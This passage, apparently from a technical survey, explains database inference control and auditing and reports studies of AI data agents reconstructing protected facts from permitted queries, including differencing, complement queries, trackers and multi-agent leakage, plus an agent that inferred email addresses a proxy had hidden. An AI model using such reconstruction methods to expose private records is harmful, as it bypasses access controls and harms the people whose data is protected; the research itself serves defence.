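The result is 0 if *x* reveals nothing about *y*, and 1 if it reveals *y* completely. Suppose the clerk first thinks that eight kinds of cargo are equally likely, which is an uncertainty of 3 bits. If the crew's speciality leaves two equally likely kinds, 1 bit remains and the result is 2/3. Morgenstern used the measure to define the "sphere of influence" of a set of data, meaning everything a reader could infer from it. A designer can work forwards from the permitted data to find what they reveal, or backwards from a secret to find the data that reveal it. But it is hard to put a number on *H*ₓ(*y*), and Denning and Morgenstern themselves thought it might be impossible. The measure also does not account for the effort needed to draw the inference. An encrypted message usually gets a result of 1, because a reader with unlimited time could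 try every key.

SRI International turned the search for paths into a working prototype called DISSECT. Garvey, Lunt, Qian and Stickel were among its developers. The tool takes a schema with levels attached and proceeds in roughly these steps:

1. It looks for pairs of tables with a high-level link between them and a second, lower-level path that also connects them.
2. It looks for columns that a user could match up because they hold the same type of data, even if the schema has no link between them. The designer has to declare which types overlap.
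3. The designer decides whether each pair of paths really means the same thing. A link between a flight and its crew's home town, for example, might be harmless.
4. For the channels that the designer wants to close, the tool raises the levels of some columns. The designer can say how costly it would be to raise each one, and the tool looks for a cheap solution.

In the flight database, DISSECT might make the crews' specialities secret. That would close the inference channel, but whoever draws up the rota would then need secret clearance.

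Once the designer has closed every channel that the tool found, no path of those kinds leads from the low-level data to the secret. The analysis assumes that a user may read everything at their own level, so it needs no query history. This guarantee therefore holds even if users pool their answers or an AI agent sends ten thousand queries.

The guarantee covers only links in the schema or in the designer's declarations. Nothing in the flight database connects the weight of a load or the name Karsholm with artillery. Raising levels also has problems. Some data are already public, and Binns pointed out that raising one item may open new channels. Su proved that even when the rules connecting the columns are known, finding the levels that keep the most data available is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case.

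### Checking each query against the user's history

The other option is to block inference at query time, with a monitor that checks each answer against the user's query history, as an online auditor does for statistics. This can leave more data available, since a clerk who never asks about flight 212 can still read the crews' specialities.

LOCK Data Views, an early project of this kind, recorded which files it had used to answer low-level users. Once those files were enough to reveal a secret, it raised the level of the user's session, the answer or the file. Ashby and colleagues doubted that keeping such records was practical, because they can become unmanageable and users can still pool their answers.

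Controlled query evaluation gives the monitor a precise logical form. Biskup and Weibert (2007), in *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation*, describe a version for databases that answer "true", "false" or "undefined", where "undefined" means that the database doesn't contain the answer. The administrator supplies a list of secrets and a set of sentences called *prior*, which contains everything the user is assumed to know before asking anything. The log starts as a copy of *prior*. For each query, a program called the censor does the following:

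1. It takes each of the three possible answers in turn, adds it to the log, and checks whether the log would then logically imply a secret.
2. It gives the true answer if that is safe. If not, it gives a false answer that is safe. If all three answers would reveal a secret, it refuses.
3. It adds the answer to the log as something the user now believes. A refusal adds nothing.

Suppose the secret is "flight 212 carries shells", and a user asks whether an explosives crew loaded the flight. The true answer is yes.

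| Contents of *prior* | Answers that would reveal the secret | Censor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "If an explosives crew loaded flight 212, it carries shells" | True | Undefined |
| Nothing | None | True |

If the rule is in *prior*, the censor falsely reports that the database has no information about the crew. If the rule is missing, the censor can't link the crew to the shells, so it answers truthfully, and a user who knows the rule learns the secret.

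Biskup and Weibert proved that their method protects every secret in the following sense. Let *Q* be any series of queries, db₁ the real database and Ψ a secret. There is always another possible database db₂ such that

cqe(*Q*, db₁, *prior*, secrets) = cqe(*Q*, db₂, *prior*, secrets),

and Ψ is not true in db₂. Here cqe stands for the whole series of answers. Because both databases would produce the same answers, the user can't be sure that the secret is true. This holds even if the user has read the list of secrets. Refusals don't leak, because the censor refuses only when all three answers are dangerous, whatever the true one is.

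The mixture of lies and refusals is useful because lying alone leads to contradictions. Suppose a flight carries both shells and mines, and each fact is a secret. A user asks whether it carries shells or mines, and the system truthfully says yes. The user then asks about each separately, and the system falsely says no both times. The three answers can't all be true, so the user knows that the system is lying. To avoid this, a system that only lies must also protect every "either-or" combination of its secrets, which makes it lie more often.

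As with statistical auditing, the guarantee requires a complete history and a full account of what the user already knows (*prior*). The queries must also be in the language that the proof covers. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) studies a cautious system that gives only the answers every optimal censor would allow. This system preserves confidentiality in Biskup and Weibert's sense for yes-or-no questions that join conditions with "and", but the result fails if users can also join them with "or".

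A user may also be nearly certain of a secret without being able to prove it, because the alternative database db₂ has to be possible but can be very unlikely. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) addresses this with a monitor that keeps a probability distribution representing each user's beliefs about the data. Before running a query, the monitor checks whether those beliefs would stay within set limits. An administrator could use it to stop a clerk from becoming more than, say, 60 percent sure about the shells. But the administrator has to supply the starting probabilities and the rules for updating them, which is harder than listing known facts.

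### The facts that nobody wrote down

Every method so far requires someone to write down what a reader could use to make inferences. DISSECT needs links and types, controlled query evaluation needs *prior*, and the probabilistic monitor needs a model of the attacker. Ashby and colleagues list what people use to infer things, and much of it is in the database: the values, the column names, and the fact that an entry is missing or has changed. The rest includes specialist knowledge of the field, common knowledge and common sense. Many researchers assumed that readers use only what the database contains, which made the problem manageable but unrealistic. Ashby and colleagues concluded that "a general solution to the inference problem is not possible", because no system can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning.

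Marks found a partial way around this. If a chain of reasoning starts and ends with data in the database, the administrator can compare the two ends directly, however many outside facts lie between them. Suppose two flights have the same weight, route and crew but different cargoes. Then no general rule leads with certainty from those three columns to the cargo, whatever else the reader knows. If there is no such pair of flights, the administrator has to assume that a rule might exist, although the pattern in the data could be a coincidence.

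This result is clever because it needs no list of outside facts, but it covers only inferences made with certainty. If 19 out of 20 such flights carry shells, a clerk who guesses shells will usually be right. The result also requires the secret to be in the database. At Norhaven, no table contains the merger, so there is nothing to compare the travel records with.

Some useful rules hold only for part of the data. *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, a project page from the University of California, Davis, gives the example of a job title that may determine salary for junior staff but not for vice-presidents, since two of them may earn different amounts. The project looked for such patterns by examining the rows that queries returned as well as the queries themselves. It covered five types of inference and didn't try to find them all.

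The outside knowledge a user needs to infer a protected fact can be ordinary. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), a framework for protecting private data in databases that people query through a language model, gives the example of a user who asks for the students who are not disabled. Anyone with a class list can then work out which students are disabled. To catch this, a monitor would have to know that the user has a class list, as most students and teachers do.

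Recent systems for AI agents still depend on lists of sensitive data. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) proposes a gate that controls which database columns a company's agents may use. In one of its tests, the list of sensitive columns contains social security numbers, email addresses and incomes. The gate restricts only the columns on that list, even where a department's policy forbids others. Such a list would not have helped Norhaven, since few people would think of a flight to Turin as sensitive.

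### What a language model changes

The defender could ask a language model to help write the list. Given the flight database and the secret, a model could easily suggest that an explosives crew points to explosives, that the weight matters, and that someone might know which units are stationed at Karsholm. In the 1990s, experts had to enter such rules by hand. In AERIE, a project at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, the defender named each secret, and the software searched for routes to it through a store of specialist knowledge built beforehand. A model could supply much of that knowledge with little manual work.

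There is some indirect evidence of how complete its suggestions would be. *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?* (2026) measured how often language models could restore parts of a schema that the researchers had hidden, and used a rule of thumb to separate the parts a model should be able to infer from those it should not.

| Hidden part | Restored, if inferable | Restored, if not inferable |
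|---|---|---|
| Columns | 61% | 19% |
| References between tables | 69% | 29% |

A defender has the full schema and faces a different task, but tools such as DISSECT follow references between tables to find inference channels. A model that misses nearly a third of the references it could infer would probably miss some of these channels too. The benchmark's recommendation is to add checks for missing columns and relationships in large or complex schemas.

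The same figures are encouraging for an attacker trying to get around the controls. Designers of multilevel databases sometimes hide a column's existence as well as its contents. Ashby and colleagues describe a company that hides the fact that its research projects have a "target platform". If a model can guess most of the inferable hidden columns from the visible ones, hiding a column's name protects less than it used to. The attacker still wouldn't know the column's contents, but would know what to look for.

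The larger problem is what a model already knows. An administrator could once reasonably guess what a clerk knew about artillery or Italian companies. With a language model, the administrator can only safely assume that it knows any widely published fact and can connect it with the data. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) treats deducing sensitive facts from innocuous data as a privacy risk in its own right, and finds that researchers have neglected it. About 92 percent of the papers it surveyed dealt with models repeating their training data or with cryptographic protection for users' chats. The remaining 8 percent covered deduction, leaks through agents and the gathering of scattered public information.

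Nobody can copy everything a model has learned into *prior*. Even a partial attempt would force the censor to give false answers or refuse more often, because each added rule can make more answers dangerous. False answers are a particular problem for companies. An air force may accept a false cargo entry to protect a mission, but a company that gives its own analysts false travel records will get the budget wrong.

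A defender can test for inference channels by giving a model the rows that an ordinary user may read and asking what it can infer from them. If the model names the merger, the company has found a channel and can restrict the travel table. If it doesn't, the company has learned much less, since a newer model, a better question or one more document might produce the answer. The defender has to find every channel because a reader needs only one. Language models will therefore help most with the obvious channels that a busy administrator would have missed. They don't restore the guarantees of controlled query evaluation, which require a complete list of what the reader knows.

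## Working out from the log whose data past queries revealed

Investigating a leak is a narrower job than closing every inference channel in advance, because the investigator already knows which fact got out. Suppose a hospital patient called Moreau starts receiving advertisements for diabetes products and demands to know who saw the diagnosis. The investigator then has to search the query log for the queries that revealed it.

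Searching the log for "Moreau" doesn't find every query that revealed Moreau's data, because a query can use a record without naming the patient. A request for everyone with diabetes returns Moreau's name without containing it. The statement `select * from patients` returns every diagnosis but contains neither Moreau's name nor the word "diagnosis".

### Replaying old queries

*Auditing Compliance with a Hippocratic Database* (Agrawal, Bayardo and colleagues, 2004) describes a system that IBM researchers built for such investigations. A Hippocratic database, named after the doctors' oath, is designed around a set of privacy principles. The operator should be able to show afterwards that it followed its own disclosure policy.

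The researchers decided against saving the result of every query. Saving large results would slow the database down, and a result doesn't always show whose data went into it. An average, for example, doesn't list the people it covers.

Their system instead saves the text of each query, along with the time, user, recipient and purpose. It also keeps old versions of the data. Whenever someone adds, changes or deletes a row, a trigger (a small program that runs automatically) writes a timestamped copy to a backlog table. To restore a table to an earlier moment, the system takes each row's last entry up to that moment and leaves out the row if that entry is a deletion.

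Suppose the restored patients table for 3 May looks like this:

| Name | Ward | Diagnosis | Days in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi | 2 | Asthma | 4 |
| Brandt | 3 | Diabetes | 10 |
| Costa | 3 | Diabetes | 6 |
| Moreau | 5 | Diabetes | 8 |
| Novak | 5 | Fracture | 3 |

The investigator describes the protected data in an audit expression, which looks like an SQL query with `audit` in place of `select`. In slightly simplified form:

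```
otherthan  treatment, by ward staff
during     1 May to 31 May
audit      diagnosis
from       patients
where      name = 'Moreau'
```

The `during` line limits the search to queries from May, and the `otherthan` line excludes a permitted use.

A record is indispensable to a query if removing the record would change the result. The system marks a logged query as suspicious if the query uses every column in the `audit` line and a protected record was indispensable to it. A column counts even if the query uses it only in a condition and doesn't output it. Here are four queries from 3 May:

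| Query | Result | Result without Moreau | Suspicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `select name, ward from patients where diagnosis = 'diabetes'` | Brandt 3, Costa 3, Moreau 5 | Brandt 3, Costa 3 | Yes |
| `select name from patients where ward = 5` | Moreau, Novak | Novak | No: doesn't use the diagnosis column |
| `select diagnosis from patients where ward = 3` | Diabetes, diabetes | Diabetes, diabetes | No |
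| `select avg(days) from patients where diagnosis = 'diabetes'` | 8 | 8 | Yes, by a special rule |

The average is 8 days with or without Moreau, so the basic definition would clear that query. Agrawal and colleagues thought this would be wrong, because some privacy systems let people refuse any use of their data in statistics. Their test therefore replaces the average with the list of values behind it, which does change when Moreau's row is removed. They do the same for queries that remove duplicates. *Auditing Queries Using Query Differentials*, a patent document describing a later approach, classes a query as safe if its result is the same without the protected record, so it would clear the average.

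Investigators need the saved versions because records change. Suppose a doctor corrected Moreau's diagnosis from diabetes to a thyroid disorder on 10 May. An investigator who reran the request for diabetes patients on today's table would see only Brandt and Costa and wrongly clear whoever sent it.

The system doesn't have to delete records one at a time. For a simple query, a record is indispensable exactly when it meets the query's conditions. If *T*τ is the table restored to time τ, a query that uses the audited columns is suspicious when

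{*r* ∈ *T*τ : *r* meets the conditions of both the query and the audit expression} ≠ ∅,

that is, when at least one record meets both sets of conditions. The system first discards queries that can't qualify, because they use the wrong columns, fall outside the dates, had a permitted purpose or contradict the audit expression. It then combines the rest into a single SQL statement and runs it on the old data.

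Agrawal and colleagues tested the system on a table of 100,000 suppliers. Updating every row took 5.2 minutes normally and about ten times as long with the backlog table switched on. Changing a single row took about three times as long. Queries that only read data, which are far more common in most databases, required no extra work beyond saving their text. With a suitable index, checking one logged query for access to one supplier took milliseconds.

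A database can also record access to protected rows while a query is running, so nobody has to replay the query later. *Auditing of SQL Queries Using Select Triggers* (Fabbri, Kaushik and Ramamurthy, 2014), a Microsoft patent application, describes a trigger that does this. But someone has to specify the sensitive rows before the query runs, whereas an audit expression can be written afterwards to cover data that nobody thought to protect at the time.

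Both techniques identify records that a query used, but a name's absence from the result can also reveal a fact, as with the list of students who are not disabled. An analyst who knows that Moreau is in the hospital could ask for all patients who don't have diabetes, receive only Adeyemi and Novak, and infer that Moreau has diabetes. Removing Moreau's row would leave the result unchanged, so the audit doesn't flag the query. Agrawal and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that users have no outside knowledge. They also considered each query in isolation.

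### Queries that link a name to a diagnosis only together

Suppose the investigator changes the `audit` line to `name, diagnosis`, to find only queries that connect the two. Someone can avoid detection by asking two questions about ward 5:

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| Names and days in hospital | Moreau 8, Novak 3 |
| Days in hospital and diagnoses | 8 diabetes, 3 fracture |

Neither query uses both audited columns, but anyone who matches up the numbers of days learns that Moreau has diabetes.

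*Auditing a Batch of SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2007) extended the method to catch this by examining a batch of queries, such as everything one analyst sent in a week. *A Unified Audit Expression Model for Auditing SQL Queries* (Goyal, Gupta and Gupta) sets out the definition, under which a batch is suspicious if some of its queries together use all the audited columns and a protected record was indispensable to each of them. The two questions about ward 5 meet this definition. So would a plain list of names and a plain list of diagnoses in no particular order, though these tell the analyst much less.

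This check uses the real data and is fast enough to be practical. Motwani and colleagues also considered a syntactic version, which uses only the wording of the queries and tests whether the batch would be suspicious in some possible database. They thought this version was more desirable but proved that it is NP-hard.

Their follow-up paper, *Auditing SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2008), introduced a compromise called weak syntactic suspiciousness, which an auditor can check efficiently for a large class of queries. A batch of queries fails if any of them use an audited column and, in some possible database, a protected record would be indispensable to those queries. This test is much broader. It would flag the request for diagnoses on ward 3, because Moreau might have been there. An auditor could also use it to refuse queries in advance without leaking anything through the refusals.

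An investigator may also want to tell someone who looked up one neighbour from someone who copied a whole ward's records. Goyal and colleagues proposed adding a threshold to the audit expression, so that the audit flags a batch of queries only if it accessed at least a given number of protected records. They also noticed that old versions of the data make an audit expression ambiguous. An audit of "everyone with diabetes" covers Moreau if it means anyone who ever had that diagnosis on record, but not if it means only those who have it in the corrected table. Their model has separate settings for the dates of the queries and the dates of the data.

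### Answers that must not change the odds

None of these tests measures how much a reader learns. In *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange*, Miklau and Suciu (2006) describe an employer who sends one person a list of names and departments, and another a list of departments and phone numbers. Even if the two recipients compare lists, they can't tell for certain which number belongs to whom. But if a department has four people, they can guess a member's number with a 25 percent chance of being right.

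Miklau and Suciu proposed a standard that rules out even partial disclosure. Known as perfect privacy, it is modelled on Claude Shannon's definition of an unbreakable cipher. Let *S* be a secret question, such as "What is Moreau's diagnosis?", and *V* a query that the database answers. The secret is safe if

P(*S* = *s* | *V* = *v*) = P(*S* = *s*)

for every possible answer *s* to the secret question and every possible answer *v* to the query. In other words, someone who sees the answer must be left with exactly the same odds as before.

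This is extremely strict. Miklau and Suciu's smallest example, put in hospital terms, has two possible patients, Moreau and Novak, and two possible diagnoses, diabetes and fracture. That makes four possible rows, each in the table with probability 1/2, so there are 16 equally likely tables. In three of them, diabetes is the only diagnosis in the hospital. If the hospital publishes its list of patients, without diagnoses, and the list contains only Novak, three tables remain possible: Novak has diabetes, a fracture or both. Diabetes is the only diagnosis in one of these, so the probability that it is the only diagnosis rises from 3/16 to 1/3. The list of names revealed something about the diagnoses because it showed that the table was small.

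An auditor can check whether a secret is safe without calculating these probabilities. Miklau and Suciu call a row critical for a query if removing it would change the answer in some possible database, not necessarily the real one. They proved that a secret is safe, whatever the probabilities of the individual rows, exactly when no possible row is critical for both the secret question and the query. The request for patients without diabetes fails this test. If Moreau had asthma, Moreau's row would appear in the answer, so the row "Moreau, asthma" is critical for both.

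The theorem also means that if several answers are each safe on their own, they are safe together. The auditor therefore needs no query history, and users gain nothing by pooling their answers. This is a great advantage over auditing sums, where three individually harmless totals revealed three salaries. But very few useful queries meet the standard. Any average that includes Moreau's row fails, for example, so a hospital that applied the standard to every patient couldn't publish its average length of stay.

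The exact test can be very slow because the problem is at least as hard as any in NP and probably harder. Miklau and Suciu suggest a faster test that compares the conditions in the secret question with those in the query and flags the query if a single row could meet both. This test sometimes flags safe queries, but it was correct on all the examples in their paper.

The proof assumes that rows are statistically independent, so a query for Novak's diagnosis reveals nothing about Moreau. But if Novak has a contagious infection and shares a room with Moreau, the diagnosis is evidence that Moreau may be infected too. Miklau and Suciu could account for some kinds of prior knowledge, but left how to handle arbitrary links between rows as an open problem.

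### Answers that must not raise suspicion

Perfect privacy counts any change in the odds as a breach, including one that makes the secret look less likely. Evfimievski, Fagin and Woodruff (2008), in *Epistemic privacy*, relaxed this for audits of past queries. Their standard asks only that no user becomes more confident of the protected fact. If *A* is the fact and *B* is what the answer revealed, then

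P(*A* | *B*) ≤ P(*A*)

must hold for every set of prior beliefs P that the auditor thinks a user might have.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Moreau has diabetes and that half of all diabetes patients leave hospital within five days. The user asks for diabetes patients who stayed five days or fewer, and the database returns no names. This rules out a short stay for diabetes. The remaining possibilities are a longer stay for diabetes, which had a probability of 25 percent, and some other illness, which had a probability of 50 percent, so the user's confidence that Moreau has diabetes falls from a half to a third. This change is a breach under perfect privacy but not under epistemic privacy.

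The standards give different verdicts on the same log:

| Request on 3 May | Answer | Moreau's record indispensable? | Perfect privacy | Epistemic privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with diabetes | Brandt, Costa, Moreau | Yes | Breach | Breach |
| Patients without diabetes | Adeyemi, Novak | No | Breach | Breach, if the user knows Moreau is a patient |
| Diabetes patients who stayed five days or fewer | None | No | Breach | No breach |
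| Novak's diagnosis | Fracture | No | No breach | No breach |

The last two rows assume that users regard patients' records as independent. The epistemic test is also quick to run under that assumption. Evfimievski and colleagues showed that, for some other families of beliefs, no efficient test exists unless P = NP.

Epistemic privacy seems the most sensible standard for an investigation, since a patient is unlikely to complain that someone now thinks they are healthier. But the investigator needs to choose the protected fact carefully, because a user who becomes less sure that Moreau has diabetes becomes more sure of some other explanation for the hospital stay. If that explanation is an illness Moreau also wants to hide, the investigator has to audit it separately.

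### Tracing the records that an agent used

Replay still works on the SQL queries that a data agent sends. If the hospital also knows the agent's read set, an investigator can find out whether Moreau's record reached the agent and through which query. For documents, the hospital would have to keep old versions of the files and record which passages each search returned.

The audit becomes less informative when an agent reads broadly. Suppose someone asks an agent how many beds are free, and it loads the whole patients table and counts the rows itself. Moreau's record was indispensable to `select * from patients`, so the query is suspicious, as are similar queries from every other agent. A human analyst would probably have done the count in SQL, and the audit would have cleared that query because it didn't use the diagnosis column. With agents, the investigator may get a long list of queries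 that all returned the diagnosis, with no sign of which tasks used it.

The batch test matters more for agents because they often fetch names in one step and diagnoses in another, then match them in the agent's context. But the investigator has to know which queries belong to the same task. If a hundred employees use the agent through one shared account, their queries form a single batch so large that it will almost certainly be suspicious.

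An auditor can't apply indispensability to the agent's conclusions. In SQL, the query's conditions determine whether a record affects the result. When a model reads forty complaint letters and reports that the night staff are overworked, there are no conditions to check, and the auditor can only find out whether one letter mattered by rerunning the analysis without it. If the agent took Moreau's diagnosis from a note in its memory, there is also no query to replay.

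The probability-based standards don't depend on how the reader reasons. Miklau and Suciu assume an adversary who calculates every probability perfectly, so no model can calculate better. But a model can draw on knowledge of how records are related, as with the contagious infection, and their proof doesn't cover most such links. The epistemic standard can account for them only if the auditor includes beliefs like the model's among those a user might have.

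An audit expression also needs a column that holds the secret, and no table at Norhaven recorded the merger. But once the merger is public, an investigator can identify the data that hinted at it and audit the `city` column of the travel table for Lindqvist, Osei and Tan. The audit will find analyst7's query from 09:15, along with queries from the travel desk, the accounts department and anyone else who looked up the March trips.

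## Agents that combine permitted query results

Without an agent, someone has to think of comparing the travel records with the staff list and the calendar to find out about the Norhaven merger, or choose the right groups and subtract the totals to find out Dodd's salary. A data agent makes comparisons like these while answering ordinary questions, so a user can learn a protected fact without knowing how to infer it or even looking for it.

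### How one request becomes a chain of queries

Suppose a budget planner at Norhaven is allowed to see payroll totals and staff lists, but not any individual's pay. The planner asks an agent why the Leeds office cost more in April than in March.

| Permitted query | Result |
|---|---|
| Total Leeds payroll, March | £412,000 |
| Total Leeds payroll, April | £417,500 |
| Number of Leeds staff in each month | 96, then 97 |
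| Leeds staff who joined or left in April | Bell joined |
| Number of Leeds staff whose pay changed in April | 0 |

The agent subtracts one total from the other and reports that the whole increase is the £5,500 monthly pay of a new employee, Bell. This is differencing again, but nobody planned an attack. The planner had asked why the totals differed.

A user can also do this deliberately. Wang and colleagues distinguish attacks in which the user chooses each query from attacks in which the user states a broad goal and the agent plans the queries. The user doesn't need to know any SQL for the second kind.

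Agents also remove most of the effort of finding an individual tracker, which could take up to 1,024 queries, or days of typing for a person. According to *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, one agent could in theory send hundreds or thousands of requests a second. Many of these requests only tell the agent what the database contains. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* describes agents that sample tables with large numbers of tiny queries, each touching new columns or tables. A log reviewer would have to find the two payroll totals among all these exploratory queries.

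### Who is asking?

Many organisations connect their agent to the database through a service account, a single login that the agent uses for everybody, so that an administrator only has to set the permissions once. But the login hides who is asking, so a user may be able to get restricted rows by asking the agent for them.

A shared account also defeats disclosure auditing. An auditor that kept one history for the account would treat the queries of two hundred employees as if they came from a single user, and would soon refuse nearly every new query.

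OpenAI's in-house agent passes each user's own permissions through to the database. This solves the identity problem but still gives the agent more access than it needs for any one task. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person with wide permissions normally opens a few records and decides what to do with them, whereas an agent with the same permissions can read every record they cover.

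Their solution is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the data. The data owner sets the most that any agent may read, and each agent's policy can only reduce that limit. The proxy checks every request, then removes forbidden rows and fields from the response before the agent receives it. The agent can't choose which policy applies, because the surrounding platform supplies its identity.

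Millstone and colleagues tested the proxy on simulated business software with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They counted a failure if protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or the agent made a forbidden change.

| | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
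| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Requested task completed | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

Under written rules, the agents disclosed less in their answers but read almost as much data. An organisation that checked only the answers would have thought the rules were working well. The proxy kept the data from reaching the agents. This left some tasks unfinished, many of which the policy was meant to block.

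In the few remaining failures, agents inferred information that the proxy had hidden. In four of 1,065 trials with the full proxy, the answer contained an employee's exact email address, although the proxy had removed it from everything the agent received. The agent had worked out the address from the person's name and the company's usual address format, sometimes while explaining why it would not disclose the address. In another trial, an agent filtered records by a hidden email field and reported how many matched. The proxy hid the addresses but not the counts, and increasingly narrow filters revealed parts of the addresses. Millstone and colleagues identified this as the old tracker problem. They suggest rounding the counts, requiring a minimum group size or limiting queries according to the user's history, but they tested none of these.

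### How often reconstruction succeeds

Wang and colleagues measured how often users who are trying to reconstruct protected data succeed. They tested four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, LAMBDA and DeepAnalyze) and two commercial services (Databricks Genie and BigQuery's conversational agent). For each of 14 kinds of attack they prepared 25 test inputs, or 350 in total. With repeats on other language models, this came to 3,075 runs. Two of the 14 kinds combine permitted queries to reveal protected data:

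| Who plans the queries | Open-source agents | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 8–44% | 0% | 12% |
| The agent | 20–40% | 4% | 12% |

The commercial services did better than most of the open-source agents, but each percentage comes from only 25 tests. BigQuery's 12 percent is three successes, and Databricks's 4 percent is one. If the true success rate against Databricks were 10 percent, all 25 tests would still fail about one time in 14. The tests are also less varied than their number suggests, since each set of 25 applies five designs to five databases.

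Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a success if it had any unauthorised effect, even one limited to a single response. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of a protected record the user recovered. They also don't isolate the effect of combining answers. Both kinds of attack could also exploit an account with excessive permissions, so some may have succeeded without any inference.

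The choice of language model made a large difference. Wang and colleagues ran the same tests on DB-GPT with four models:

| Who plans the queries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 16% | 28% | 32% | 44% |
| The agent | 8% | 8% | 4% | 40% |

With the first three models, reconstruction succeeded less often when the agent did the planning. This is likely because a model asked to plan the whole job can detect its purpose and refuse. A model that receives one harmless question at a time has much less reason to refuse. If so, better safety training will help more against attackers who leave the planning to the agent than against those who plan the questions themselves.

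Newer models have since replaced all four, and Wang and colleagues tested the commercial services in May 2026. It is hard to say how the results would differ today, because a more capable model may be better at recognising an attack but is also better at putting the answers together. The study also doesn't cover cases like the budget planner, because every test involved someone trying to cause harm. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents reveal protected facts to users who ask honest questions.

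### Training a model to notice inference

An organisation could instead train the SQL-writing model to recognise when the next answer would reveal too much. *SAFENLIDB* takes this approach. The model receives the database schema, a list of security rules in ordinary language, the earlier questions and the new one. It reasons about whether answering would break a rule, then writes the query.

Its developers identified nine types of unsafe conversation. Some are direct requests or attempts to override the model's instructions. Others rely on inference:

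- A complement query asks for everyone outside the protected group, as with the students who are not disabled.
- Progressive targeting narrows a group step by step.
- Extreme-value ordering uses the highest or lowest values to identify someone.
- Aggregation inference works from totals and averages.

Attention redirection hides any of these among unrelated questions.

Real examples of such conversations are scarce, so the developers had a language model generate them from 2,000 synthetic databases. For many unsafe conversations, they made a safe counterpart by replacing a query the inference needed. They added written reasoning to each of the 28,883 examples and trained two small models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate it.

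Next, the developers had each model produce eight responses to an example, and software checked whether the safety verdict and the SQL were right. Each model then learned to prefer correct responses to incorrect ones. If only one of the two parts of a bad response was wrong, the developers replaced the correct part with the same part of a good response, so that the model would learn from the actual mistake.

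They compared the trained models with 13 existing language models, a separate model acting as a guard, rule-based checks and differential privacy. On SecureSQL, an existing benchmark with 932 examples, the results included these:

| System | Inference attacks refused | Attacks using prior knowledge refused | Safe requests allowed | All requests judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFENLIDB* (Llama3-8B) | 69.5% | 54.0% | 79.1% | 64.4% |
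| Llama3-8B before training | 56.9% | 77.3% | 43.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 89.1% | 45.5% | 60.2% |
| Rule-based check of the SQL | 29.7% | 30.2% | 46.4% | 37.1% |

The last column also covers direct attacks and requests that only look suspicious. About half the examples are safe, so 64.4 percent is not far above the roughly 50 percent that guessing would score. Much of the improvement came from allowing more safe requests. The trained model became better at spotting inference but worse at refusing attacks that draw on what the user already knows, which are the hardest for any auditor to anticipate.

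On ShieldSQL, the developers' own benchmark, the same model judged 84.6 percent of 540 examples correctly, compared with 79.4 percent for the best untrained model. ShieldSQL came from the same process as the training data, so the score probably overstates the method's accuracy. Differential privacy protected the data in this comparison but answered none of the safe queries exactly, which is a harsh test for a technique that works by adding noise.

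The conversations were also very short, with one to three questions in the training examples and an average of about two in ShieldSQL. An agent may send dozens of queries for a single task. When the attacker inserted unrelated questions, the trained model caught only 63.9 percent of the attacks, its lowest score for any attack type on ShieldSQL. A long analysis contains many unrelated queries even without an attacker.

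Newer work has made more progress with forbidden columns than with inference. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) restricts the model's output so that its queries use only permitted columns. The method reduced leakage to zero for every open-source model on two benchmarks. It would not have protected Bell, whose pay the agent worked out from permitted data. *PIMENTO* (2026) deals with the noise that differential privacy adds. A question often has several correct SQL versions, and some need less noise because one person's record affects the answer less. Its benchmark of 4,559 questions tests whether a system finds the best version.

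Neither benchmark covers a whole investigation by an agent. In their survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across a database, documents, tools, memory and messages to other agents under a single privacy policy.

### Several agents that each hold a harmless part

Organisations sometimes divide their data among several agents, such as one for customer records and another for insurance claims. Each agent can refuse questions about its own sensitive data, but none can see what the others have answered.

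Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested what happens when someone questions several agents that each hold different data. In their main example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third holds insurance claims. By combining their answers, an attacker learns that a man with no diagnosed heart condition has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and infers that he is probably worried about his heart.

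They built 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion and others with a harmless one. The attacker was a language model, Qwen3-32B, which received a correct plan for which agents to ask and in what order. The results therefore show roughly the most that could leak, since a real attacker would have to find the plan. The defending agents had different amounts of information to help them decide whether to answer:

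| Defending model | Own data only | Plus a list of sensitive combinations | Plus past queries | Shared history and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% | 35.8% | 29.8% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% | 33.7% | 39.1% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 75.9% | 92.1% | 88.0% |

The figures are the share of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed. Giving the defender past queries helped GPT-5 a great deal and Gemini a little, but Qwen did slightly worse with them. A record of earlier queries is only useful to a defender that can work out what they reveal together.

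In the last column, the agents pool their histories and any one of them can veto an answer. Patil and colleagues also had each agent vote several times without seeing the others' histories, and refuse if any vote was against answering. Qwen then blocked 97.1 percent of the sensitive scenarios and Gemini 92.7 percent. Much of the benefit in the last column may therefore come from giving the defenders more chances to refuse, rather than from sharing histories.

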